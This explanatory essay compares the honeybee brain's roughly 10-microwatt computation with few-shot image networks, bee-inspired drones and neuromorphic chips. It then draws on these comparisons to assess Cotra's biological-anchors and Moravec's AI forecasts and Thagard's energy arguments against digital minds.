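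Shor agreed about versatility, citing an experiment in which bees sorted abstract figures by their symmetry with about 85% accuracy. Shah guessed that an AI with broad abilities would keep only a twentyfold saving instead of a thousandfold one, a reduction by a factor of 50. Recounting ResNet-12's operations also reduces the saving by a factor of 50, but the two corrections are independent, and applying both would leave no saving.

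The bee's total would also be lower if only part of the mushroom bodies works on the images, which may be the case. Carlsmith assumed that classifying images takes up between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex. If the same shares apply to the mushroom bodies, the bee's total falls to between 6 × 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per choice. Shor judged that the bee would do worse in the comparison even at the lowest share. ResNet-12, at the recounted 5 × 10⁹ FLOP for five images, needs more operations than the bee across this whole range, while the smaller prototypical network falls within it.

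These shares are hard to justify for an insect, and nobody has measured how many of a bee's neurons contribute to such a choice. Another commenter pointed out that if bees had only this task, they would probably have evolved to do it with far fewer neurons. The bee's neuron count therefore partly reflects the other tasks its brain performs.

### Learning from few examples

Bees usually learn a visual task from fewer than ten different images, although they may need to see each one many times. In an experiment with human faces, their choices became fairly reliable only after about 30 exposures. Shor suspects that much of the repetition teaches a bee what the experimenter wants, and that the bee learns the images themselves sooner. The 2004 experiment supports this, because the bees went from matching identical pictures to matching categories without further training.

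ResNet-12 also learns each new category from one example, but only because Lee and colleagues first trained it on tens of thousands of labelled photographs from other categories. Training on an image takes roughly three times as many operations as classifying it. One pass through 40,000 images would therefore take about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 130 joules at 10¹² operations per joule, and training normally takes many passes. A bee's brain running on 10 microwatts uses 36 joules in six weeks, about the lifespan of a summer worker.

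This comparison favours the bee, which inherits a brain that evolution has adapted to flowers and landscapes. The energy used in that adaptation is unknown. A trained network, however, can be copied to any number of machines, so its training energy per choice can become negligible.

By early 2021 the best networks reached about 90% accuracy on this benchmark, far above the level estimated for bees. A commenter on Shor's post wrote that storing weights as 8-bit integers and dropping weights close to zero can cut a network's computing requirements at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy. These methods save energy only if the hardware supports them.

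### Energy per choice

A bee's brain running at 10 microwatts uses 50 microjoules in five seconds. A chip that does 10¹² operations per joule, about the rated maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, would use 20 microjoules for Shor's 2 × 10⁷ FLOP, which would appear to make it more efficient than the bee's brain.

The table repeats the calculation with the recounted operations and a more realistic efficiency of 10¹⁰ operations per joule. This is slightly higher than the efficiency of Nvidia's B300 when it ran a small language model for one user.

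| Network and images per choice | FLOP | Energy at 10¹² per joule | Energy at 10¹⁰ per joule | Multiple of the bee's 50 microjoules, at 10¹⁰ per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12, Shor's estimate, one image | 2 × 10⁷ | 20 microjoules | 2 millijoules | 40 |
| Prototypical network, five images | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 140 microjoules | 14 millijoules | 280 |
| ResNet-12, recounted, one image | 10⁹ | 1 millijoule | 100 millijoules | 2,000 |
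| ResNet-12, recounted, five images | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 millijoules | 500 millijoules | 10,000 |

The prototypical network gives the fairest comparison because its accuracy is closest to the bees'. It would use about three times as much energy as the bee on an ideal chip and a few hundred times as much on a realistic one. A chip designed for a network this small could keep all the weights beside the arithmetic units, which might bring its energy use closer to the ideal chip's.

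All these figures assume that the machine uses energy only while it calculates. A small computer that drew 5 watts for the whole five seconds would use 25 joules, half a million times as much as the bee's brain. With its 50 microjoules, the bee's brain also steers, keeps the bee balanced and remembers the way back to the hive.

Even if the near-parity in Shor's original figures held, the chip would be less efficient than the brain. If all of the brain's energy goes to the 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, each operation uses 2.5 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule), 1/400 of what it would use on the ideal chip. The network comes close to parity only because it needs a thousandth as many operations. Parity on one task would therefore show that the task needs little computation. A robot running a hundred such programs at once could use a hundred times the energy, while the bee's brain would still use 50 microjoules.

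### Flying home with Bee-Nav

Navigation is a better test of a machine because bees depend on it to survive. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) flew a small drone home with a method they call Bee-Nav. It combines two abilities found in bees. One is path integration, which tracks where home is by adding up every direction and distance travelled. The other is a memory of how the surroundings look near home, which corrects the errors that build up during path integration.

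Before a honeybee starts to forage, it makes short flights around the hive to learn the area. The drone similarly loops around its home, staying within a few metres. In the outdoor version, it stops at 36 points and takes a 360-degree picture at each. Path integration provides the direction and distance to home at each point, so nobody has to label the pictures. A small neural network then learns to predict that direction and distance from a picture alone.

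On a longer trip, the drone first uses path integration to fly in a straight line to where home should be. It then turns in the direction the network predicts, moves forward by 13% of the predicted distance plus 10 centimetres, takes a new picture and repeats the process. The steps get shorter as it approaches home, which prevents it from overshooting.

Path integration only has to bring the drone back into the area the network has learned. In simulations with errors as large as the real drone's, 99% of return flights ended within a circle covering 3.84% of the total flight area. With a compass, which limits errors in direction, the circle shrank to 0.24%.

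Ou and colleagues used two networks, one with 868 adjustable weights (3.4 kilobytes) and another with 10,820 (42.3 kilobytes). They counted a flight as successful if the drone came within half a metre of home. The drone succeeded on all 48 flights in a 10 × 10-metre arena, which tested only the network, and on all 17 full trips of 30 to 110 metres. On trips of 200 to 600 metres across an open field, where they used the larger network, it succeeded 70% of the time. It succeeded on four of five of these flights in light wind and two of four in strong wind.

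Ou and colleagues helped the drone by placing objects on the open field as landmarks. They also ended each flight themselves when the drone was close enough, because it could not recognise its home. Bee-Nav learns only one place, whereas a honeybee finds a hive entrance several kilometres away and remembers many other places.

Most of the training also took place on a laptop. Training took 2 to 3 minutes for the small network and 30 minutes for the large one. In *Peer Review File* (2026), the referees' reports published with the paper, one referee noted that the first draft made the use of a laptop hard to discover. Ou and colleagues then added tests in which the drone's own computer did the training, and all 32 of those flights in the small arena succeeded. The long outdoor flights still relied on the laptop.

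Another referee asked why the paper emphasised memory instead of energy. Ou and colleagues report that detailed maps take up about a thousand times as much memory as their networks, but memory is a poor guide to the number of operations, because a network can use the same weight at many points in an image. If the small network applied all 868 weights at every pixel of a 192 × 1,800 picture, it would need 300 million multiply-accumulates, over half as many as ResNet-12 needs for its much smaller image. The true number is probably much lower, since such networks usually skip most positions, but it can't be calculated from the network's size of 3.4 kilobytes.

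The paper doesn't report how much power the networks used. They ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer that draws about 5 watts under load, 500,000 times as much as a bee's brain. Ou and colleagues think the networks could run on a microcontroller, the kind of simple processor found in household appliances, but they have not yet flown a drone this way. A microcontroller drawing a tenth of a watt would still use 10,000 times as much power as the bee's brain.

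### The bee's compass on a chip

Path integration takes very few neurons, so engineers have tried to build the circuit that does it. The central complex, a region in the middle of an insect's brain, tracks the insect's heading and combines it with speed to compute the way home. A model of this circuit based on bee anatomy has fewer than 100 neurons and can steer a simulated insect home even with up to 20% noise in its neurons.

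In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2023) ran such a circuit on BrainScaleS-2, a neuromorphic chip whose neurons are analog electronic circuits. The chip guided virtual bees home in a simulated environment, about a thousand times faster than real neurons would. This shows that the circuit works in hardware, but the experiment did not include a real robot's unreliable sensors.

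InsectNeuroNano, the European project that Mikkelsen coordinates, aims to do the same job with light. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the project's goal is a chip that lets vehicles navigate without GPS. Light could replace the dense wiring between artificial neurons, which takes up space and uses energy.

The project builds on *Implementing an insect brain computational circuit using III-V nanowire components*, in which Winge, Limpert and colleagues (2020) designed the innermost part of the navigation circuit, a ring of eight neurons that each represent one direction. Every neuron inhibits the others, most strongly the one opposite, so activity settles around a single point on the ring that marks the insect's heading.

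Each artificial neuron is a T-shaped semiconductor wire about a thousandth of a millimetre long. It has two light detectors that respond to different wavelengths, one for excitation and one for inhibition. The difference between their currents drives a tiny light source, which shines into a thin layer shared by all eight neurons. The strength of each connection depends on the neurons' positions and on the pattern in which they emit light.

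Winge and colleagues simulated the components with values from earlier experiments and put the results into the full navigation model. The simulated insect still found its way home. The team did not build the ring, and the model's memory and steering parts were conventional software.

Since then, researchers have built some of the parts. Photonics Online (2025) reports that individual nanowire devices on a silicon chip have sent light signals directly to one another. It also reports a projection from models that each operation could use as little as one femtojoule, which is equivalent to 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That would match the efficiency of a bee's brain performing 10¹⁰ operations per second on 10 microwatts. The complete navigation chip is still under construction, according to the European Commission.

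The projection also depends on speed. In the 2020 simulation, 3 volts across a resistance of 30 million ohms limits each neuron's output circuit to about 0.3 microwatts. At that power, the circuit uses a femtojoule in three nanoseconds. If the neuron stayed on for a millisecond, a typical timescale for a real neuron, it would use 300,000 times as much energy. About 30 such neurons would draw as much power as a bee's whole brain. Newer devices may draw less, but a circuit like this would probably have to work in short bursts and switch off in between to reach the projected efficiency. The final chip will also need power for its sensors, memory and connections to the vehicle.

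### Recognising patterns by moving

A bee can reduce the work its brain has to do by moving its eyes past the right part of an object. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a simulated bee that had to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. The model is "neuromorphic" in that it imitates the layout of a brain, but it ran as an ordinary simulation, not on a neuromorphic chip.

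The model takes in an image as five overlapping patches, as if the bee were flying sideways past it. Each patch covers 75 × 75 light-sensitive cells, which feed 625 neurons in the first visual layer, 250 in the second and 50 in the third. Signals from the earlier patches reach the third layer after a longer delay, so all five arrive together. A simulated mushroom body then learns which pattern earns a reward, and the activity of a single output neuron represents the bee's preference.

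MaBouDi and colleagues first exposed the visual layers to 50,000 sequences of patches from 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes, without any reward. Neurons in the third layer came to respond to edges at particular angles moving in particular directions, much like neurons recorded in real insects. When they replaced these learned connections with random ones, the model could not tell the two signs apart.

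The results depended heavily on how the simulated bee moved:

| What the simulated bee scanned | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Lower left corner, normal speed | at least 98% |
| Lower half, normal speed | at least 96% |
| Whole pattern, normal speed | 60–63% |
| At three times normal speed | 70% |
| No movement | 60% |

Real bumblebees also tend to scan the lower part of these patterns, and they fly close before deciding. The model failed when it viewed the patterns from more than 10 centimetres away. The bees in the 2004 maze experiment had to choose from a distance, which is another reason to doubt that the 60% in that experiment was the best that bees can do.

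The first two visual layers need at most about 156,000 connections between them, roughly an eightieth of the number of weights in ResNet-12. So good scanning can replace some computation, though telling two simple signs apart is far easier than sorting photographs. Scanning also takes energy, since a hovering honeybee's body uses thousands of times as much power as its brain. The bee has to fly to the flower anyway, so the extra energy for a brief scan may be small. If a robot hovered only to get a better view, its total energy use would have to include the hovering.

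### Drones flown by a neuromorphic chip

The best measured power figures for an insect-like task come from a drone flown with Intel's first Loihi chip. Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues at Delft University of Technology described it in *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2024). The drone's camera reported only changes in brightness, and a spiking network of 28,800 neurons used these signals to estimate the drone's movement 200 times a second. A final layer turned the estimates into flight commands. The drone could hover, land and move sideways, even while turning.

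Running the network added 7 to 12 milliwatts to the chip's power, about a thousand times what a bee's brain uses. At 200 updates a second, each update used 35 to 60 microjoules, about as much as a bee's brain uses in five seconds. But the chip also drew 0.94 watts when idle, so its total power was nearly 100,000 times the bee brain's. Reducing the energy per spike further would barely change that total, so a chip for such a small network would first have to stop drawing power when idle.

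Bee-Nav and the Loihi drone have flown, while the other systems have worked only in simulation or as separate components. Each does only a small part of what a bee does.

| System | Task | Network size | Power or energy | Demonstrated so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee-Nav | Return home | 868 or 10,820 weights | About 5 watts for the computer (estimated) | Real flights of up to 600 metres |
| Loihi drone | Hover, land and move sideways | 28,800 neurons | 0.94 watts idle, plus 7–12 milliwatts | Real flights |
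| BrainScaleS-2 | Guide a virtual bee home | Central-complex circuit | No comparable figure | Real chip, simulated bee |
| InsectNeuroNano | Track heading | 8 neurons, from a model of fewer than 100 | 1 femtojoule per operation (projected) | Light signals between devices |
| Sheffield model | Tell two signs apart | 925 neurons in three visual layers, plus a mushroom body | No hardware figure | Computer simulation |

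## What the comparison implies for animal-level AI

People sometimes infer that if brains are a million times more efficient than computers, a machine with an animal's abilities must need a million times more hardware. This confuses the power that a computation draws, which is its operations per second times the energy per operation, with the number of chips it occupies:

number of chips = operations per second needed ÷ operations per second per chip

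If a chip uses a million times as much energy per operation as a brain, doing the brain's operations on it takes a million times the power and raises the electricity bill by the same factor. The number of operations stays the same, and the number of chips needed depends on how fast each chip is.

### One accelerator and a hundred million bees

An AI accelerator that draws 1 kilowatt and does up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10¹² per joule, could do the arithmetic for 100,000 emulated bee brains. This assumes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per bee, the best estimate for an efficient emulation with simple neurons. The same kilowatt would power 100 million real bee brains at 10 microwatts each.

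Memory bandwidth further lowers the number of bees one chip can simulate. A bee-sized version of the whole-fly model updates a million neurons 10,000 times a second. If the neurons are stored in the accelerator's main memory, each update moves 82 bits, for a total of about 100 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, which draws about a kilowatt, can move about 8 terabytes per second, enough to simulate about 80 bees.

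| Resource | Needed for one bee | Bees per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Power, in a living brain | 10 microwatts | 100 million |
| Arithmetic, efficient emulation | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 |
| Arithmetic, every synapse updated at every step | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 100 |
| Memory traffic, scaled-up fly model | 100 gigabytes per second | 80 |

With 80 bees on the chip, each emulated bee draws 12.5 watts, about 1.25 million times as much as a real bee's brain. The real brain would therefore be about a million times more efficient at the whole task, but emulating it would take only an eightieth of one chip. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one emulated bee would cost about $11 a year. The fly model leaves out learning and much else, so a complete emulation could need many more chips because it would require more operations and memory.

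Energy per operation affects how fast a chip can run, because a chip can only get rid of so much heat. Halving it would let a chip do up to twice as many operations per second on the same power. But a chip's speed rating already reflects this limit, so anyone who estimates the hardware needed by dividing by the rated speed and then multiplying by the efficiency gap counts the gap twice.

### What a ten-microwatt brain proves

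A bee's brain proves that a physical system weighing a milligram can steer a flying animal, find its way home and learn new flowers on about 10 microwatts. A digital chip may not be able to do the same on that power, because a bee computes with ion channels and stores its memories in the synapses that use them.

At 10¹² operations per joule, 10 microwatts supports 10⁷ operations per second, which matches only the lowest estimate of the bee brain's computation, the one based on retinal neurons. At the theoretical limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for conventional chips, the same power would support several times the operations an efficient emulation needs, but only if fetching data took no energy. Digital bee brains running on 10 microwatts may therefore be possible, but the evidence for this has to come from the physics of chips rather than from bees.

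*Is the mind a program?*, an essay on whether brains run anything like software, gives a reason to expect digital chips to remain less energy-efficient than brains. Keeping software separate from hardware lets a digital computer run any program, but it uses energy, and hardware built for a single program can avoid some of that overhead. According to the essay, neuromorphic computers could be up to 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors. The estimates for the fly simulation suggest a smaller advantage, about 130-fold at one spike per neuron per second.

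A bee's tasks might require less hardware than its brain contains. The brain evolved under the constraint that its cells must grow, feed themselves and fit inside a bee's head. An engineer without those constraints might find a design that needs fewer operations.

### From bee to mouse to human

The formula that gave 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the bee can also be applied to larger brains. At Carlsmith's central values, each synapse takes 3 FLOP/s and each neuron another 10,000. The memory column uses Moravec's assumption of one byte per synapse.

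| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s | Memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 0.05 |
| Honeybee | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Mouse | 7 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 200 |
| Human | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000 |

The accelerator above could do the arithmetic for about 770 mouse brains, and four accelerators could do it for one human brain. Storing the synapses of these brains would take far more hardware. A B200 holds about 180 gigabytes, so a human brain's synapses would need more than 5,000 of them, and a mouse's would need slightly more than one.

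Moravec observed in 1998 that computers had kept roughly a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second throughout their history, and that brains seemed to have the same ratio. His estimates for a honeybee, a billion bytes and a billion instructions per second, also fit. AI accelerators have several thousand times less memory relative to their speed, so a brain emulation would fill their memory long before it used all their processing capacity.

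These figures are as uncertain as those for the bee. A program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a mouse brain and 10¹⁹ for a human brain. Neuron counts are also an imperfect guide to ability, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum.

By the central estimates, single chips have for years been able to do enough arithmetic to match a mouse's brain. Nobody has yet built a machine with a mouse's whole range of behaviour, so something other than arithmetic must be missing, such as suitable software, training or bodies.

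### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to turn such numbers into a date is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

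Cotra started from a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times more, because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. She then estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Neural networks tend to do a fairly fixed amount of arithmetic per parameter, which implied about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The computation needed for training followed from:

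training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP that the model does in one subjective second, the time in which it does what a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. K × P^α is the number of such experiences needed, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra considered any value of H from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the training computation ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on H.

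Those medians come from three of her six hypotheses, with short, medium and long horizons. The other three drew on the computation in a human lifetime, the size of the genome and the computation done by all animals during evolution. She weighted the six and compared the result with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, which gave a median date of about 2050.

According to Shor, Cotra had supported the link between brains and models by noting that computer vision models were about as capable as bees while using a similar amount of computation. Shor tested this claim and found that the network needed a thousand times less computation than the bee. Applying that factor to the human brain gave 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a transformative model. With no other change to Cotra's model, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor considered the result too uncertain for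 such a large shift and suggested 2045. Shah guessed that the saving was twentyfold and also arrived at about 2045.

The recount of the network's operations removes much of the reason for either change. The saving ranges from about 4-fold to 140-fold, depending on the network and how many images it has to process, and Shah's correction for the bee's versatility would reduce it further. The comparison is too sensitive to the choice of network to justify moving a forecast by 15 years, but it does support the weaker claim that bees and networks are within a few orders of magnitude of each other on this task.

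One commenter on Shor's post objected that the comparison covers only running a network, while most of the computation goes into training it. Another pointed out that Cotra's method assumes researchers will know the right algorithm by the time the hardware is affordable. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* raises the related possibility that the brain relies on a "special sauce" of undiscovered principles. Uncertainty about these principles could outweigh everything else in the forecast, and people who think they matter a lot have little reason to be persuaded by the calculation.

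The inference from energy to hardware may also have influenced the forecast. *Open Thread 422*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays commenter David Schneider-Joseph's argument about Cotra's estimate that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. He noted that the estimate drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on the FLOP per watt of Nvidia's V100 chip. Most of these have little to do with the quality of learning algorithms and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

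In the V100 comparison, the brain is 300 times more efficient than the chip, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, if the chip does 5 × 10¹³ operations per second on 300 watts and the brain does 10¹⁵ on 20 watts. But that ratio measures electricity used per operation, so it gives no reason to expect a model to need 300 times more operations than a brain. A defender could reply that the comparisons only show how far engineers usually lag behind evolution. Cotra's final adjustment was also smaller, a factor of ten.

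### How the forecast has fared

The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computation would drive progress and roughly predicting how much companies would spend on it. But he thinks that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that current expectations run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

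Most of the error came from the growth rate of effective compute, which is the amount of computation available for training, adjusted for how well algorithms use it. Cotra forecast growth of 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch gave 10.7-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to factors of about 2,200 and 1.5 million. The biggest difference was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold that Cotra assumed.

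Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Alexander's explanation is that the 2012 benchmark was an easy task with little left to gain, while methods for the most advanced models still had much room to improve. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input.

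John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development. The median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander says this matches current expectations, but two forecasts agreeing is weak confirmation when the event hasn't happened. The revised date is also a better test of the growth rates than of the anchors, because with fast exponential growth over 12 or more orders of magnitude, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s shifts the date by only about a year.

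Critics had anticipated parts of this. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two inputs, and named algorithmic progress as a poorly supported one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it gave inputs such as algorithmic efficiency a single value instead of a range. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such approach has appeared so far, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates.

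### Moravec's forecasts

Hans Moravec had been making this kind of forecast since the 1970s, and his memoir *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) lists his revisions. According to the memoir, the orthodox view in AI at the time was that existing computers were already fast enough. His adviser John McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, while Moravec thought it needed about a million times more computing power.

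| Date | Estimate for a human brain, operations per second | Basis | Machine expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | A national project on the scale of Apollo, in about ten years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neurons | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The estimate rose a hundredfold, but the later dates hardly changed, because computers were also getting cheaper faster than Moravec had expected. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware, and he expected cheap machines to reach the brain's level in the 2020s.

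His hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that launched in 2025 at $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second. The match is approximate, because an arithmetic operation on a graphics card is less flexible than a general instruction, but it is close for a forecast made 25 years ahead.

Moravec's forecasts for animal-level robots were less accurate. He expected robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. He expected the lizard-level machines to be as big as people and to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by 2010, but general household robots were not, and no robot had the abilities of a mouse by 2020. Meanwhile, AI systems learned to write essays and software, which no lizard or mouse can do, so AI has not gained abilities in the order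 that animals evolved them.

Robots in 2004 had the computing power that Moravec's scale predicted. He reported that vehicles from his company, Seegrid, steered themselves with about a billion operations per second, which he equated with a guppy's brain. At his rate of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, that also matches a honeybee's brain. The vehicles could find their way around a building, but a guppy or a bee can also feed itself, avoid predators and reproduce.

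Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, also checked his scale against chess. By his measure, machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of the human brain's computing power. He thought Garry Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would support the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a guess of a thousandth would have fitted a brain with over 30 times as much computing power. The brain's efficiency can vary widely between tasks, and in mental arithmetic it is closer to a quadrillionth.

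### The cost of finding the circuits

A honeybee's brain uses ten microwatts to run circuits that already work. The bee inherits most of what it needs to fly, walk and recognise food, and it learns the rest within a few weeks. The brain's power consumption therefore does not indicate how much computation it takes to find those circuits.

| Process | Computation, FLOP |
|---|---|
| One honeybee's brain over six weeks, at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
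| Training GPT-3 in 2020 | 10²³ |
| A leading model in 2026, if training grew 3.6-fold a year | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| All honeybee brains over 30 million years | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

The accelerator described earlier could do a bee's lifetime of operations in about 36 seconds at its rated speed. If training an artificial bee required only the computation for learning within a lifetime, researchers could train thousands a day on a single chip.

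The honeybee estimate in the table is an illustration that assumes 100 million colonies of 30,000 bees, roughly as many colonies as beekeepers have today. Their brains would together draw about 30 megawatts, nearly the same as the El Capitan supercomputer. At 10¹⁵ operations per joule, they would perform 3 × 10³⁷ operations over 30 million years. The estimate leaves out all the ancestors in which the insect brain evolved before there were honeybees.

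The last row is Cotra's evolution anchor, which assumes that finding an intelligent design takes as much computation as animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Alexander gives it as 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times more, and notes that nematode worms are so numerous that one can ignore every other animal in the estimate.

These totals probably overstate what engineers would need. Most of the activity in those brains kept animals alive rather than testing new designs. Each animal's life gives natural selection little information beyond how many offspring it left, whereas a training program can adjust every parameter after every batch of examples. Engineers can also start from data that people have already produced.

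But the anchor counts only the computation in animals' brains and omits their environment, which a training program might have to simulate in detail. Evolution may also have been lucky. People could only have arisen on a planet where it produced intelligent life, so its record on Earth may make the search look easier than it usually is. This matters less for insect-level abilities if insects, octopuses and vertebrates evolved complex learning separately, as seems likely.

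The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have stored in it. A honeybee's genome has about 250 million base pairs, which can hold about 500 million bits. Naming the target of each of a billion synapses among a million neurons would take 20 bits per synapse, or 20 billion bits. The genome is about 40 times too small to list the bee's connections, so it must encode rules for growing them. Moravec thought that an insect's genome could specify every connection, but he was considering a brain of 100,000 neurons. Cotra's genome anchor applies the same idea to humans and assumes that a transformative model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

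A developer needs to train a model only once and can then distribute copies, as companies now do. Moravec predicted this in 1998, expecting large computers to do the training and cheap robots to receive the finished copies. A bee colony has to grow and teach each brain separately. Shor suggests comparing what a bee learns in its lifetime with what a trained model such as GPT-3 learns from the examples in a prompt. Under that comparison, training corresponds to evolution, so the large amount of resources it uses doesn't show that a model learns less efficiently than a bee.

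### Where power is the limit

Energy per operation matters most for very large training runs and very small robots. At 10¹² operations per joule, training with 10³¹ FLOP, the low end of Cotra's medians, would use 10¹⁹ joules, about a tenth of the world's annual electricity use. Training with 10⁴¹ FLOP would use about a billion times the world's annual electricity. Better algorithms can reduce the number of operations needed. A threefold reduction every year for six years would cut the energy for the smaller run about 700-fold, to about 4 terawatt-hours. The developer would still benefit greatly from more efficient chips.

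In a data centre, the few watts needed to run a bee-sized model cost little compared with the chip, but a flying robot the size of a bee could not supply them. A hovering honeybee uses about 53 milliwatts, including the power for its muscles. The Loihi drone's chip drew about 18 times as much while idle, and even a microcontroller drawing 100 milliwatts would use nearly twice as much as the bee.

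Weight also limits how much energy a flying robot can carry. A good battery stores about 0.9 joules per milligram, so a 50-milligram battery would hold 45 joules. That would keep a robot that needs as much power to hover as the bee in the air for about 14 minutes, or for 5 minutes if it also carried the microcontroller. A computer drawing a milliwatt would shorten the flight by only about 15 seconds. Such a robot therefore needs a computer that uses about a thousandth of the power of the drone's, but it could still use a hundred times as much as a bee's brain.

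A larger robot can supply more power to its computer. A one-kilogram drone typically needs over a hundred watts to hover, so a 5-watt computer shortens its flight by less than 5%. A robot of any size could also send its camera images to a data centre for processing, though the radio uses power and the delay makes it harder to avoid obstacles.

*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) identifies speed and memory handling as the main gap between artificial and natural intelligence. It proposes that closing this gap would lower costs and let machines fill niches where animals still greatly outperform them. Small flying robots are a clear example, and they may benefit more from progress in low-power memory than from faster arithmetic.

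### Arguments from energy against digital minds

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from the brain's use of energy. In 2022 Paul Thagard used it to attack substrate independence, the idea that minds and computations don't depend on any particular material. He argued that real-world information processing depends on energy, and that energy depends on the material that supplies and uses it, so information processing also depends on the material.

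Thagard concedes that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He uses the phrase to mean that changing one thing causes important changes in another. In that sense, the argument shows that changing the material changes how fast a computation runs and how much energy it uses. Defenders of substrate independence can accept this, since they claim that the same computation could run on both materials, however much its speed and energy use differ.

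Speed is a better objection, because an animal that recognises a predator too late will die. But simulations of the fly's brain already run in real time. Thagard also cites an estimate that a neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, the output of a nuclear power plant. Scaling this down by neuron count gives about 6 kilowatts for a bee, which an ordinary house can supply. So neither speed nor power rules out running the simple insect models built so far on digital computers, although more detailed ones could be slower.

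Thagard applies the same reasoning to a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. He objects that chips are too large, differ from neurons in their timing and need a different energy supply. These are serious problems for an implant, but a model that runs entirely on a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on glucose.

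Thagard thinks that perception, emotion and consciousness may depend on biological mechanisms that a copy of the neurons and synapses would leave out. He argues that a simulated mind might not be conscious, just as a simulated ocean wave isn't wet. The analogy fits navigation less well, because a program that computes the way home can steer a real drone there. It is still disputed whether a program could also produce feeling, and measurements of power can't settle the question. Thagard doesn't think that energy makes AI impossible, but he cautions against assuming that a computer can reproduce human thought.

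*Is the mind a program?* bases its doubts on how brains evolved. New mechanisms usually reuse existing processes, so the brain becomes a tangle with no layer of software that someone could extract and run elsewhere. This matters more for emulation than for task matching, which doesn't copy the brain. The fly model offers some evidence on each side. Most of its predictions were right even though its neurons were very simple, but it missed the role of a neuron type that seems to work through slow chemical signals. If many behaviours depend on such signals, an emulation will need more biological detail, and possibly much more arithmetic.
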